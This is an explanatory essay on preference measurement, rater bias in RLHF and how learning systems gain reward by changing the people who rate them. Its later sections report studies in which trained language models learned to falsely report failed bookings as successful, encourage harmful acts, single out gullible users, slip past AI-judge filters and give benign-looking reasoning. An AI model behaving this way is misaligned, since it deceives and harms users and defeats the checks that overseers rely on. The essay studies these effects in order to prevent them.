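Economists have traditionally distrusted self-reports because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately, but Beshears and colleagues think self-reports deserve some weight. In US figures from 2002, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year, which suggests that cigarette sales overstate how much people want to smoke. Self-reports can also provide evidence about preferences when there is no choice to observe. For example, an observer can ask a diner four hours before dinner how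 many courses they plan to eat, well before the dessert tray arrives.

Someone who changes what people buy may also change what they say. Beshears and colleagues suggest trusting choices more when people are confident in them. This works for index funds, where buyers of the cheap funds are more confident. It would have failed in the e-book experiment, where the readers who faced persuasion were about as confident as the others. Bernheim recommends using self-reports more carefully, as clues to what people would choose if they understood the consequences. For instance, if people misjudge how they will feel about a long commute, the satisfaction of actual commuters can help predict where better-informed people would choose to live.

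The last method relies on *informed choosers*, meaning experts and people with relevant training. A little training usually isn't enough. In one experiment, workers were given a two-page survey that described how their employer would match their savings, but it didn't lead them to join the plan. They were old enough to withdraw the money without penalty, so by not joining they gave up free money. Beshears and colleagues would give extra weight to people with substantial expertise and no conflict of interest. A broker with twenty years' experience may know the market well and still recommend the fund that pays the highest commission. They also note that some "education" is little more than marketing.

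Independent experts are probably the hardest of these sources for a seller to corrupt when the product is something like a high-fee index fund, because the seller would have to fool people who understand the product or pay them secretly. Expertise is less useful for questions of taste, since a sommelier can tell a drinker which bottle is overpriced but not which one the drinker will enjoy most.

Beshears and colleagues require several of these measures to agree before a government gives advice. Such agreement is persuasive when the measures have unrelated weaknesses. But a single advertising campaign can affect what people buy, what they say they like, and what they learn in a company seminar, so three measures may agree because the same company influenced all of them.

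### Discarding suspect choices

Another approach relies only on people's choices but discards some of them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a decision by its options and its *ancillary conditions*. These are features, such as the default or how the options are presented, that may affect the choice but that an outside evaluator wouldn't count as part of what the person gets. They say a person *unambiguously* chooses one option over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

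Suppose an investor picks the expensive fund after talking to a salesperson and the cheap fund after reading a table of fees. The choices conflict, so the method doesn't rank the two funds. In other cases it gives a range. If the price someone will accept for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on how the question is put, Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. This is a cautious way to handle conflicting evidence, but an interested party can make it nearly useless. A seller who can talk the same person into paying $20 widens the range to between $3 and $20.

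To get a sharper answer, Bernheim and Rangel would delete choices that people made under suspect conditions, above all when they misunderstood their options. In one of their examples, an American visitor to Britain looks only to the left before stepping into the road, and nobody would infer that the visitor wants to be hit by a car. Evidence that a choice is suspect could come from brain science, from a simple test of what the person knew, or from the person saying they had overlooked something. If the investor's salesperson misstated the fee, the analyst can delete that choice, and the cheap fund then ranks above the expensive one.

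Bernheim and Rangel rejected the idea that an analyst could avoid this judgment by going with whatever the person chooses most often, partly because people may understand a decision best under rare conditions. This is a danger when a company controls the conditions, because it can show the confusing version of a page to a million customers and the clear version to a thousand. Asking people which of their choices they stand by doesn't settle the matter either, because their answer is also a choice made under particular conditions.

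The main objection is that nobody can decide which conditions are suspect without already having a view of what is good for the person. Bernheim acknowledges that common definitions of a mistake are circular, because economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and infer true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015) make a related criticism of behavioural economics more broadly in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They question the idea that each person has an inner rational agent whose preferences an economist could find by removing the person's errors.

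Bernheim separates what people want from their beliefs about how to get it. For example, Norma is choosing between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, and she picks the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it holds bananas. An observer can call this a mistake without having any opinion about fruit, because her error is about what is in the box. Thoma (2021) also defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach against Sugden's critique, but argues that it requires economists to fundamentally rethink why they should defer to people's choices.

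This answer is convincing for a hidden fee or for the broken bicycle that Bill sold to Anne. An analyst who discards those choices only has to believe that people should know what they are buying. The answer is less convincing when advertising has changed someone's tastes. Discarding a choice based on the new taste means deciding that the old one matters more, which is a view about welfare. The same problem arises when someone chooses a salad after lunch but a sandwich when hungry, since neither choice rests on a false belief about food.

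Even when the issue is factual, somebody has to decide which facts matter, such as whether a reader needs to know that a book is sponsored or only what the book is like. Bernheim and Rangel suggest provisionally excluding choices made under doubtful conditions, then checking whether the conclusions change when those choices are put back. The disagreement over those conditions doesn't matter if the ranking stays the same, and if the ranking changes, everyone can at least see which judgment is responsible.

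Goldin and Reck raise the more practical problem that most data sets show each person choosing under only one set of conditions, so an analyst can't tell whose choices would change under others. The analyst also can't use the approach to learn anything about people whose choices do change, and these are the people an interested party has managed to influence.

### Why agreement among raters can mislead

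Developers who collect ratings for RLHF often treat disagreement between raters as a sign of poor data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that reward models commonly learn to predict the majority's label, and that developers remove or give less weight to comparisons on which raters disagree a lot. These practices make sense if disagreement comes from carelessness, but they can do damage if the raters share a bias.

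In the worked example, two raters would agree 53% of the time without any push and 61% of the time if both feel the push of 1.5 toward A. The push makes their ratings more consistent but also makes the ranking wrong. Testing a reward model on fresh ratings from the same people won't expose the problem, because a model that always predicts A will match 73% of those ratings, while one that always predicts B, the better answer, will match only 27%.

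Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit ratings for one possible shared bias. They suggest that raters who work for long periods under stress, or with disturbing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction $f$ of the ratings come from people in that state, and the state raises their chance of preferring such an answer by $\delta$, the overall share preferring it rises by $f\delta$. If a fifth of the ratings are affected and the increase is 15 percentage points, the overall share rises by 3 points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't reduce this bias, even if they all work independently.

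Raters at the same company may also influence one another or share the same experiences, and then a large workforce contains less information than it seems to. For groups of $n$ raters whose answers have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the ratings are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to detect. Chance typically moves the result by about 7 percentage points with 48 independent ratings, compared with about 1.6 with 1,000, and a movement of 7 points would easily hide a shift of 3.

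A shift of that size can still matter after training. If it raises the rate at which one answer is chosen over another from 50% to 53%, the fitted difference in reward rises by about 0.12. In RLHF, developers usually penalise the policy for moving far from its starting model. In an idealised version of this training with penalty strength $\lambda$, the extra reward multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which more than triples them if $\lambda$ is 0.1.

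All these figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have no direct evidence that stress has biased the ratings behind any particular model. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from people who moderate harmful content, and it is unclear how many of them also compare chatbot answers. The arithmetic is much better supported than this particular bias. The same calculation applies to any influence raters share, including a preference for confident answers. It also applies to AI judges, since a model that rates thousands of answers has the same biases when rating each one.

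Checking whether raters are consistent with themselves catches some problems that comparing them with each other would miss. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies in two sets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

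However, a rater can consistently answer the wrong question. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while the developer also wants answers that are supportive or practical. That rater would give the same ratings week after week and pass tests of reliability. To find the problem, the developer would have to ask raters how they understand the word, or compare how different groups use it.

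To detect bias from stress, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for ratings that drift during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts. Such drift would point to stress, but not conclusively, because the prompts or instructions may have changed at the same time. They also propose controlled studies that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review because the stress could harm the raters. If the researchers assigned the conditions at random, the difference between the groups would measure the bias directly, as switching off the seller's push does in the worked example.

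## How a learning system can gain by changing the feedback it receives

Outside influences, such as a seller's pressure or a rater's stress, can bias people's choices. The system that learns from those choices can also influence them. For example, a chatbot writes the answers that people rate, and a video site picks the videos that people can click on.

### The feedback loop

The system acts, for example by showing a video or answering a question. Its action changes the person's options, how those options look, or what the person believes and likes. The person then responds with a click, a rating or another request. Developers use the response as training data or as a *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase. Training adjusts the policy, which then determines the next action.

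A training objective has an *influence incentive* if a system can raise its score by changing the person who gives the feedback. Even without such an incentive, a feedback loop can mislead a recommender, because it learns only about the items it displays. Suppose a streaming service shows each new user one thriller and one documentary, then always recommends the genre with the higher click rate so far. One user would click on 60% of documentaries and 50% of thrillers. There is a 20% chance that this user clicks on the first thriller and skips the first documentary. The click rate for documentaries is then zero, while the rate for thrillers will always stay above zero, so the service never shows this user another documentary. After a year, it has plenty of data on thrillers but none that reveals its mistake. The service doesn't benefit from this mistake, since documentaries would have brought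 more clicks.

An assistant can earn more reward by changing how it presents a choice. Suppose a developer rewards a travel assistant whenever a user accepts its first suggestion. If the assistant asks whether the user wants the 9 a.m. or the 11 a.m. flight, many users will pick 11. If it asks, "Shall I book the 9 a.m. flight, so that you have the afternoon free?", most will say yes. The leading question earns more reward, and the bookings become evidence that people like early flights. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mentions a more extreme case, in which an algorithm rewarded when a user enters the correct password can raise its score by giving the user the password while nominally asking for it.

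A chatbot can also raise its ratings by changing the user's mind. Suppose a user worries about a flaw in a business plan the chatbot drafted. The chatbot can fix the plan, or it can persuade the user that the flaw doesn't matter. If either approach works, the user clicks thumbs-up, and the data doesn't show which approach the chatbot used.

Training can favour persuasion without the chatbot intending anything. Suppose it starts by repairing the plan half the time and reassuring the user the other half. Repairs are difficult and earn a thumbs up 60% of the time, while reassurance earns one 80% of the time. The developer trains each new version to imitate the replies that users approved. Reassurance makes up 57% of replies after one round, 81% after five and 95% after ten. The developer never asked for reassurance, and the training procedure contains no information about whether the flaw was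 real.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy with the best possible score makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition doesn't depend on intent, so it also covers side effects. For example, a system rewarded only for behaving randomly may still change its users, although their preferences play no part in its score. It is hard to decide what "doing nothing" means for a product such as a news feed, which has to show something.

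### Choosing a goal by choosing whom to ask

Armstrong and colleagues study systems that learn what their goal is while already pursuing it. Their main example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will ask one parent and adopt whichever career that parent names. Success is easier for a banker, so the child can expect 10 points under the banker goal and 1 point under the doctor goal. The child wants as many points as possible under whichever goal they end up with.

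Whether the child can exploit this arrangement depends on what the parents are likely to say.

| What the child believes about the parents | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other would say | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
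| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child can only find out what they think. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* when facts outside the learner's control determine the goal, so the learner can only discover it.

If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother brings 10 points and asking the father brings 1, so the child asks the mother. This process is *riggable*, meaning that the learner's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up learning. A process can be riggable even when the answers are uncertain. If the mother had a 70% chance of saying "banker" and the father a 40% chance, the child would expect 7.3 points from asking her and 4.6 from asking him.

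When the parents' answers are independent and evenly balanced, neither parent is more likely to name the easier career, so the child can't improve the odds by choosing whom to ask. But the choice can still determine the goal. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking certainly right, while asking the father makes it certainly wrong. The child therefore can't be discovering an existing fact about the right career.

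These definitions can be written in symbols. Let $h$ be the full history of what the learner did and observed, $\pi$ its policy, and $R$ a possible goal, written as a function that scores histories. The learning process is a rule that gives each goal a probability $P(R \mid h)$. It is unriggable if the average goal

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. It is uninfluenceable if

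$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ is a possible state of the world. In an uninfluenceable process, the history affects the learner's beliefs about which world it is in, but each world has its own fixed probabilities for the goals.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: if the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average goal, and therefore the same best behaviour. But this uninfluenceable process can have strange goals. For the child whose parents answer independently, these include one and a half times the banker goal minus half the doctor goal, which neither parent would recommend.

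### Unnecessary questions and avoided answers

A learner with a riggable process may accept a loss under every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career she names. If she is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child still asks her, because asking her scores 9 and asking him scores only 1. Yet asking her is worse than asking him whichever of the two careers is used to score the choice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never involves such a certain loss, and that for any riggable process the goals can be relabelled so that the best policy does.

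They also simulated the example with a robot on a small grid. Money lay one step away in one direction and a stethoscope one step away in the other. The father was next to the robot and the mother was two squares away. Reaching the money earned 10 points under the banker goal, reaching the stethoscope earned 1 under the doctor goal, and every move subtracted 0.1. The robot learned by trial and error, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

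When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the robot walked to the mother and back before taking the money. It could predict her answer, but it had to hear her say it to fully adopt the banker goal. The detour reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the robot avoided asking them. Until it asked, its goal gave the two careers equal weight, so going straight for the money was worth 4.9 under that goal. Under the correct goal, this earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

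When the parents' answers were independent, the robot asked the father because he was closer. This robot averaged 2.45 points by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for a robot that asked her.

A chatbot could behave similarly if it controlled when to request a rating. It might request ratings after easy tasks but not after difficult ones. The ratings would be honest and come from real users, but the chatbot would have chosen which tasks were rated.

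Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers must work out a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but it also requires a clear definition of the original process.

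### A chess player that learns to lose

An unriggable process can still produce the opposite of what its designer wanted. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin flip decides which colour a system will play in a chess game. If the coin lands heads, the system plays white and earns a point if white wins. If it lands tails, the system plays black and earns a point if black wins. Before the flip, however, the system can swap the two goals without changing which side it plays.

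If the system makes the swap, it earns a point when its opponent wins. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing deliberately is much easier than winning. A system that wins half its games when it tries to win, and loses nearly all when it tries to lose, can raise its expected score from about 0.5 to almost 1 by swapping.

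A developer who counted how often the system adopted each goal would see nothing unusual. To find the problem, the developer would have to compare the goal with the colour in each game. The swap would fail under an uninfluenceable process, because the coin alone would determine the goal.

### A person whose preferences change

The child can choose which parent's opinion to hear, but the opinions are fixed. Carroll and colleagues study systems that can change the opinions themselves. They start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step and collects rewards. They let the reward for an action depend on the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which the system's actions can alter.

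If the person judges each action as it happens, the total reward over $H$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$ and $R_{\theta_t}$ gives the person's evaluation of it at that moment. $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect maximise this total. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, including any changes that earlier recommendations produced.

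In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them, but seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system later does nothing for one step, he returns to his original state.

| Action | Bob's rating before influence | Bob's rating after influence |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

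Showing the material at every step yields −100 the first time and +100 each time after that, for a total of $100(H-2)$, compared with $10H$ for never showing it.

| Horizon | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

The system therefore gains by influencing Bob if the horizon is three steps or longer. A stronger initial objection would only lengthen the horizon required. If Bob rated the first exposure at −1,000, the system would still gain by influencing him over 13 steps or more.

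Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two cognitive states, where the change is permanent and every action has a predictable effect. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after influence than it could be without it, influence is the best policy over a long enough horizon. The initial loss of reward happens only once, so it matters less as the number of steps grows.

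The examples are deliberately simple. Real people rarely change their political outlook after one video, and no rating system would measure their reactions so neatly. The examples still show that the objective can reward influencing people, which is enough to refute the idea that maximising people's satisfaction at every moment must be safe.

### Whether Bob is worse off

A defender of the objective could argue that if the ratings are accurate, the system should influence Bob, because he gains far more satisfaction afterwards than he loses at the start. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument requires adding ratings from two versions of Bob as if they used the same scale. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such comparisons make sense, even if the ratings are measured without error.

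Bob may really object to being influenced even if he didn't rate influence low enough to prevent it, because the rating he needs depends on the horizon and on how much he would enjoy the material later. If the original Bob lowered his rating strategically, the influenced Bob could raise his own, and the two could keep adjusting their ratings indefinitely.

Carroll and colleagues also give a more appealing example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates nudges at −100 at first, but at +100 once she has more energy. Many people would approve of the trainer but object to what happened to Bob. A formula that uses only the ratings and the effects of each action has to treat the two cases alike. Telling them apart requires information about what the influence was and whether it was legitimate.

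### Short and long horizons

The system doesn't gain from influencing Bob over only one or two steps, so a developer might try to prevent such influence by training the system to optimize only for the immediate response. Carroll and colleagues find that this prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others.

A short horizon can make influence impossible to learn. If teaching someone a difficult idea or changing a habit takes ten steps, a system trained over five steps can never complete it. A short horizon can also make influence not worthwhile, as in Bob's case, because there isn't enough time for later gains to make up for the initial loss.

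But a system with a short horizon can also miss later losses. Suppose an accurate headline earns 2 points, while a misleading one earns 3 but leaves the reader so disillusioned that later headlines earn nothing. A system that counts only the next response will show the misleading headline. One that looks further ahead will show the accurate headline first, because the misleading one would earn 1 extra point now but lose at least 2 at the next step. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. They warn that the same change could let a recommender discover strategies that take longer to work, such as making users addicted.

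Adjusting the horizon by small amounts doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the system gains from influence only when the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps. In another, more contrived one, it gains at every odd horizon and no even one.

When people give their ratings also matters. Bob gave the first exposure −100 because the model used his opinion from before the exposure changed him. If he rated the material afterwards, he would give it +100, and influencing him would be rewarded within a single step. People rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, so a persuasive answer can affect its own rating even when training considers only that answer.

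### Fixing the person's initial preferences

Another way to remove the gain from changing Bob would be to record his preferences at the start and score everything afterward against them. Armstrong and colleagues call such a goal uninfluenceable, because nothing the system does later can change what Bob wanted at the beginning. A developer does something similar by fitting a reward model to someone's judgments once and then training a system on that model for a long time.

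This protects Bob if the developer records his preferences before he encounters any conspiracy theories. If the developer records them afterwards, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest for some other reason, the system would draw him back in, because the action scores +100 under his recorded preferences even though it scores −100 under his present ones. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodically updating the reward model may not help, because a person kept in the same state will express the same preferences again.

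They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

An assistant that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that scores by this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, rating it −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. The assistant has changed what Derek wants, although it earns no reward for the change itself.

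A system that promises to serve what people wanted at the start therefore avoids one form of manipulation, but it also ignores good reasons for changing one's mind. Someone who learns that a treatment is dangerous should be able to stop wanting it. A rule based only on when a preference formed can't distinguish that person from someone the system misled.

### Early research on recommenders

Researchers were studying this problem in recommender systems before chatbots became widely used. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. It might change what individual users like, or it might drive away the users who are hard to predict.

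Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that a learning algorithm can act on. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click does not account for its long-term effect on users, so it may be unable to act on an incentive to change them. Changing the training procedure can enable it to do so, even if the developer keeps the same measure of success.

They tested this with a simple repeated game in which the learner can take an extra half point now or give it up to gain a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on its present reward should always take the half point, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. When the groups were large, many learners gave up the half point. Those learners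 had often gained a full point by doing the same in the previous round, so the outer layer tended to select them.

A company can create a similar outer layer without meaning to. If it tests several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most user activity, it selects for effects that take a month to appear, even if it trained each version only to get the next click. A short training horizon is therefore a less reliable protection than it seems.

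In a simulated news service, the outer layer made click predictions more accurate, but users' interests also moved further and faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the audience. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation by making users more interested in a topic each time they saw an article on it. The experiment therefore shows that a training method can amplify drift, but it does not measure how much real news readers' interests drift.

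Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, defined the problem causally. A recommender exploits *user tampering* if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users like. This definition is useful because it compares two policies, so no one has to guess what the system intended.

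Researchers simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies that found exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

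A system can therefore get more clicks by annoying such a user. If the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post stays at 40%, showing 30 of them brings 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise that chance to 75%, those eight would bring about 0.8 clicks and the 22 left-wing posts shown afterwards would bring 16.5, for a total of about 17.

The algorithm found a strategy of this kind. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their views, then showed them mostly right-wing posts until the halfway point and mostly left-wing posts after that. It reversed the order for right-wing users, and used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training. It couldn't polarise the centrist user, so it recommended what that user already liked.

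A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards. It chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the learning algorithm repeatedly produced polarisation that looked deliberate when it could have scored about as well without it. The result also suggests that a developer might lose little engagement by preventing the behaviour. But the simulation had only three sources and a built-in route to polarisation, and they acknowledge that it is less informative about how tampering would appear on a real platform.

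### Evidence from real feeds

Field experiments have often found smaller effects than the simulations might suggest. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations have also found little evidence that these systems trap people in "filter bubbles" of like-minded content.

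Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible explanation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed and paid them to use that feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

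| Outcome | Change after switching on, in percentage points | Change after switching off, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

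The changes after switching on were all statistically significant, but those after switching off were not. A small sample can't explain the difference, because the switching-off comparison had 3,759 participants and the switching-on comparison had 1,206. Switching in either direction didn't affect which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards the two parties.

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's feed algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organisations. It led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off. Co-author Philine Widmer told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that the team had expected some effect on attitudes but not one that was "so clearly one-directional".

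The two groups may have differed in other ways. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed were a minority who may have been unusually sensitive to the change. The experiment also covered only one platform during one summer, and the effects were modest. Switching the algorithm on moved people by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of political attitudes.

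The experiment supports part of the feedback loop. The feed changed some people's opinions and which accounts they followed, and those accounts then affected what they saw next. Activity on the platform also rose, but the experiment doesn't show that changed opinions caused the increase, or that X's training had favoured conservative posts because they changed people. The algorithm could have promoted those posts for other reasons and changed opinions as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues also regard it as an open question whether today's recommenders have discovered harmful long-term strategies.

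The lasting effect also complicates the most reliable way to correct for an interested party's influence, which is to remove it for a random group and compare that group with the others. This works for a ticket fee, because buyers who see the full price can respond to it at once. But when the algorithm was turned off on X, users still followed the accounts they had added while it was on. A researcher who tested only people already using the algorithmic feed would have found almost no difference between the groups, and could have concluded that the feed had never influenced them.

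## What happened when language models were trained on users' approval

In theory, a system rewarded for people's approval can get more reward by changing what they approve of. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to do this in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved acceptably in almost all test conversations. Other language models played the users.

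In each round, the assistant talked with many simulated users, who rated it. The researchers then adjusted the assistant so that replies with a thumbs up became more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely. They repeated this with the updated assistant until approval stopped rising. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and covered four kinds of use.

| Setting | What the simulated users did | What the assistant learned |
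|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of support | To encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to steer them away from booking |
| Advice | Wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, and gave higher ratings later if they did it | To leave out the dangers and encourage them to go ahead |
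| Politics | Asked questions that revealed their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking setting depends least on the user being unusual. Users are annoyed to hear that a booking has failed and pleased to hear that it has succeeded, and they cannot check at that moment. A false claim of success therefore earns a better rating than the truth, even from a sensible and honest customer.

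Unlike the chatbots that promoted books on a sponsor's behalf, the assistant had no instructions to deceive anyone. The training method only strengthened whichever of its randomly varying replies had pleased people, without searching for manipulative strategies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

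The experiment provides little evidence on whether influence brings more reward over longer horizons, as the theory predicts. The researchers tried training over up to ten steps, but this was so unstable that it didn't produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two.

### Singling out the users who could be influenced

In the first experiments, every user was *gameable*, meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. This is plausible for the failed booking but not for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, in which most gave sensible feedback and the rest were gameable.

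The assistant saw a short description of each user. At first, the descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while those of other users suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. It could learn this from any difference between the descriptions that helped predict who would approve, even one unrelated to gullibility.

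Training produces this split because it earns the most approval. Encouraging everyone would annoy 98% of users, and encouraging no one would miss the extra approval from the other 2%. The same ability that lets an assistant personalise its replies, for example by giving beginners simpler explanations, also lets it learn which users will approve of bad advice.

Targeting of this kind is hard to detect with standard tests. The researchers ran the trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and many scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. Nothing in the benchmark questions suggested that a gameable user had asked them.

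Feedback from paid raters is somewhat safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It can learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share, but it can't easily adapt to one person. This protection is weaker when raters write the prompts themselves, since their prompts may reveal something about them.

### Safety data and AI judges

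Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. But the models' benchmark scores improved, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the safety data was working.

The researchers also had an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the assistant learned from them. They gave the judge either a simple question about harm, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations but used them as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced harm, but none was best in every setting.

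In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is arguably worse for users, because someone who is falsely told that a booking succeeded will eventually find out, while someone who is talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking tool was broken.

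The judge failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, it caught much of the harmful material, but the assistant still learned to behave badly from borderline replies that got through. In booking and advice, the judge often missed the problem altogether. Training favours whatever influence a filter fails to recognise.

Reading a model's reasoning may not expose the problem either. The researchers asked a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users to write down its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. An inspector who looked only for openly malicious reasoning would usually have found none. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate users.

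### What simulated users can show

Williams and colleagues instructed some of the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and the assistant learned to give them. A sceptic could object that this put the weakness into the simulation. The researchers accept that their simulated users don't represent people in general, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. But they argue that the result needs only a small minority of real users who sometimes approve of harmful answers, because they want validation, judge too soon or can't see what the assistant did.

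This defence convincingly supports the claim that training can find and exploit such users if they exist. But the experiment can't show how common they are, how strongly they would react, or whether the clues that identify them in real conversations are as clear as a written description.

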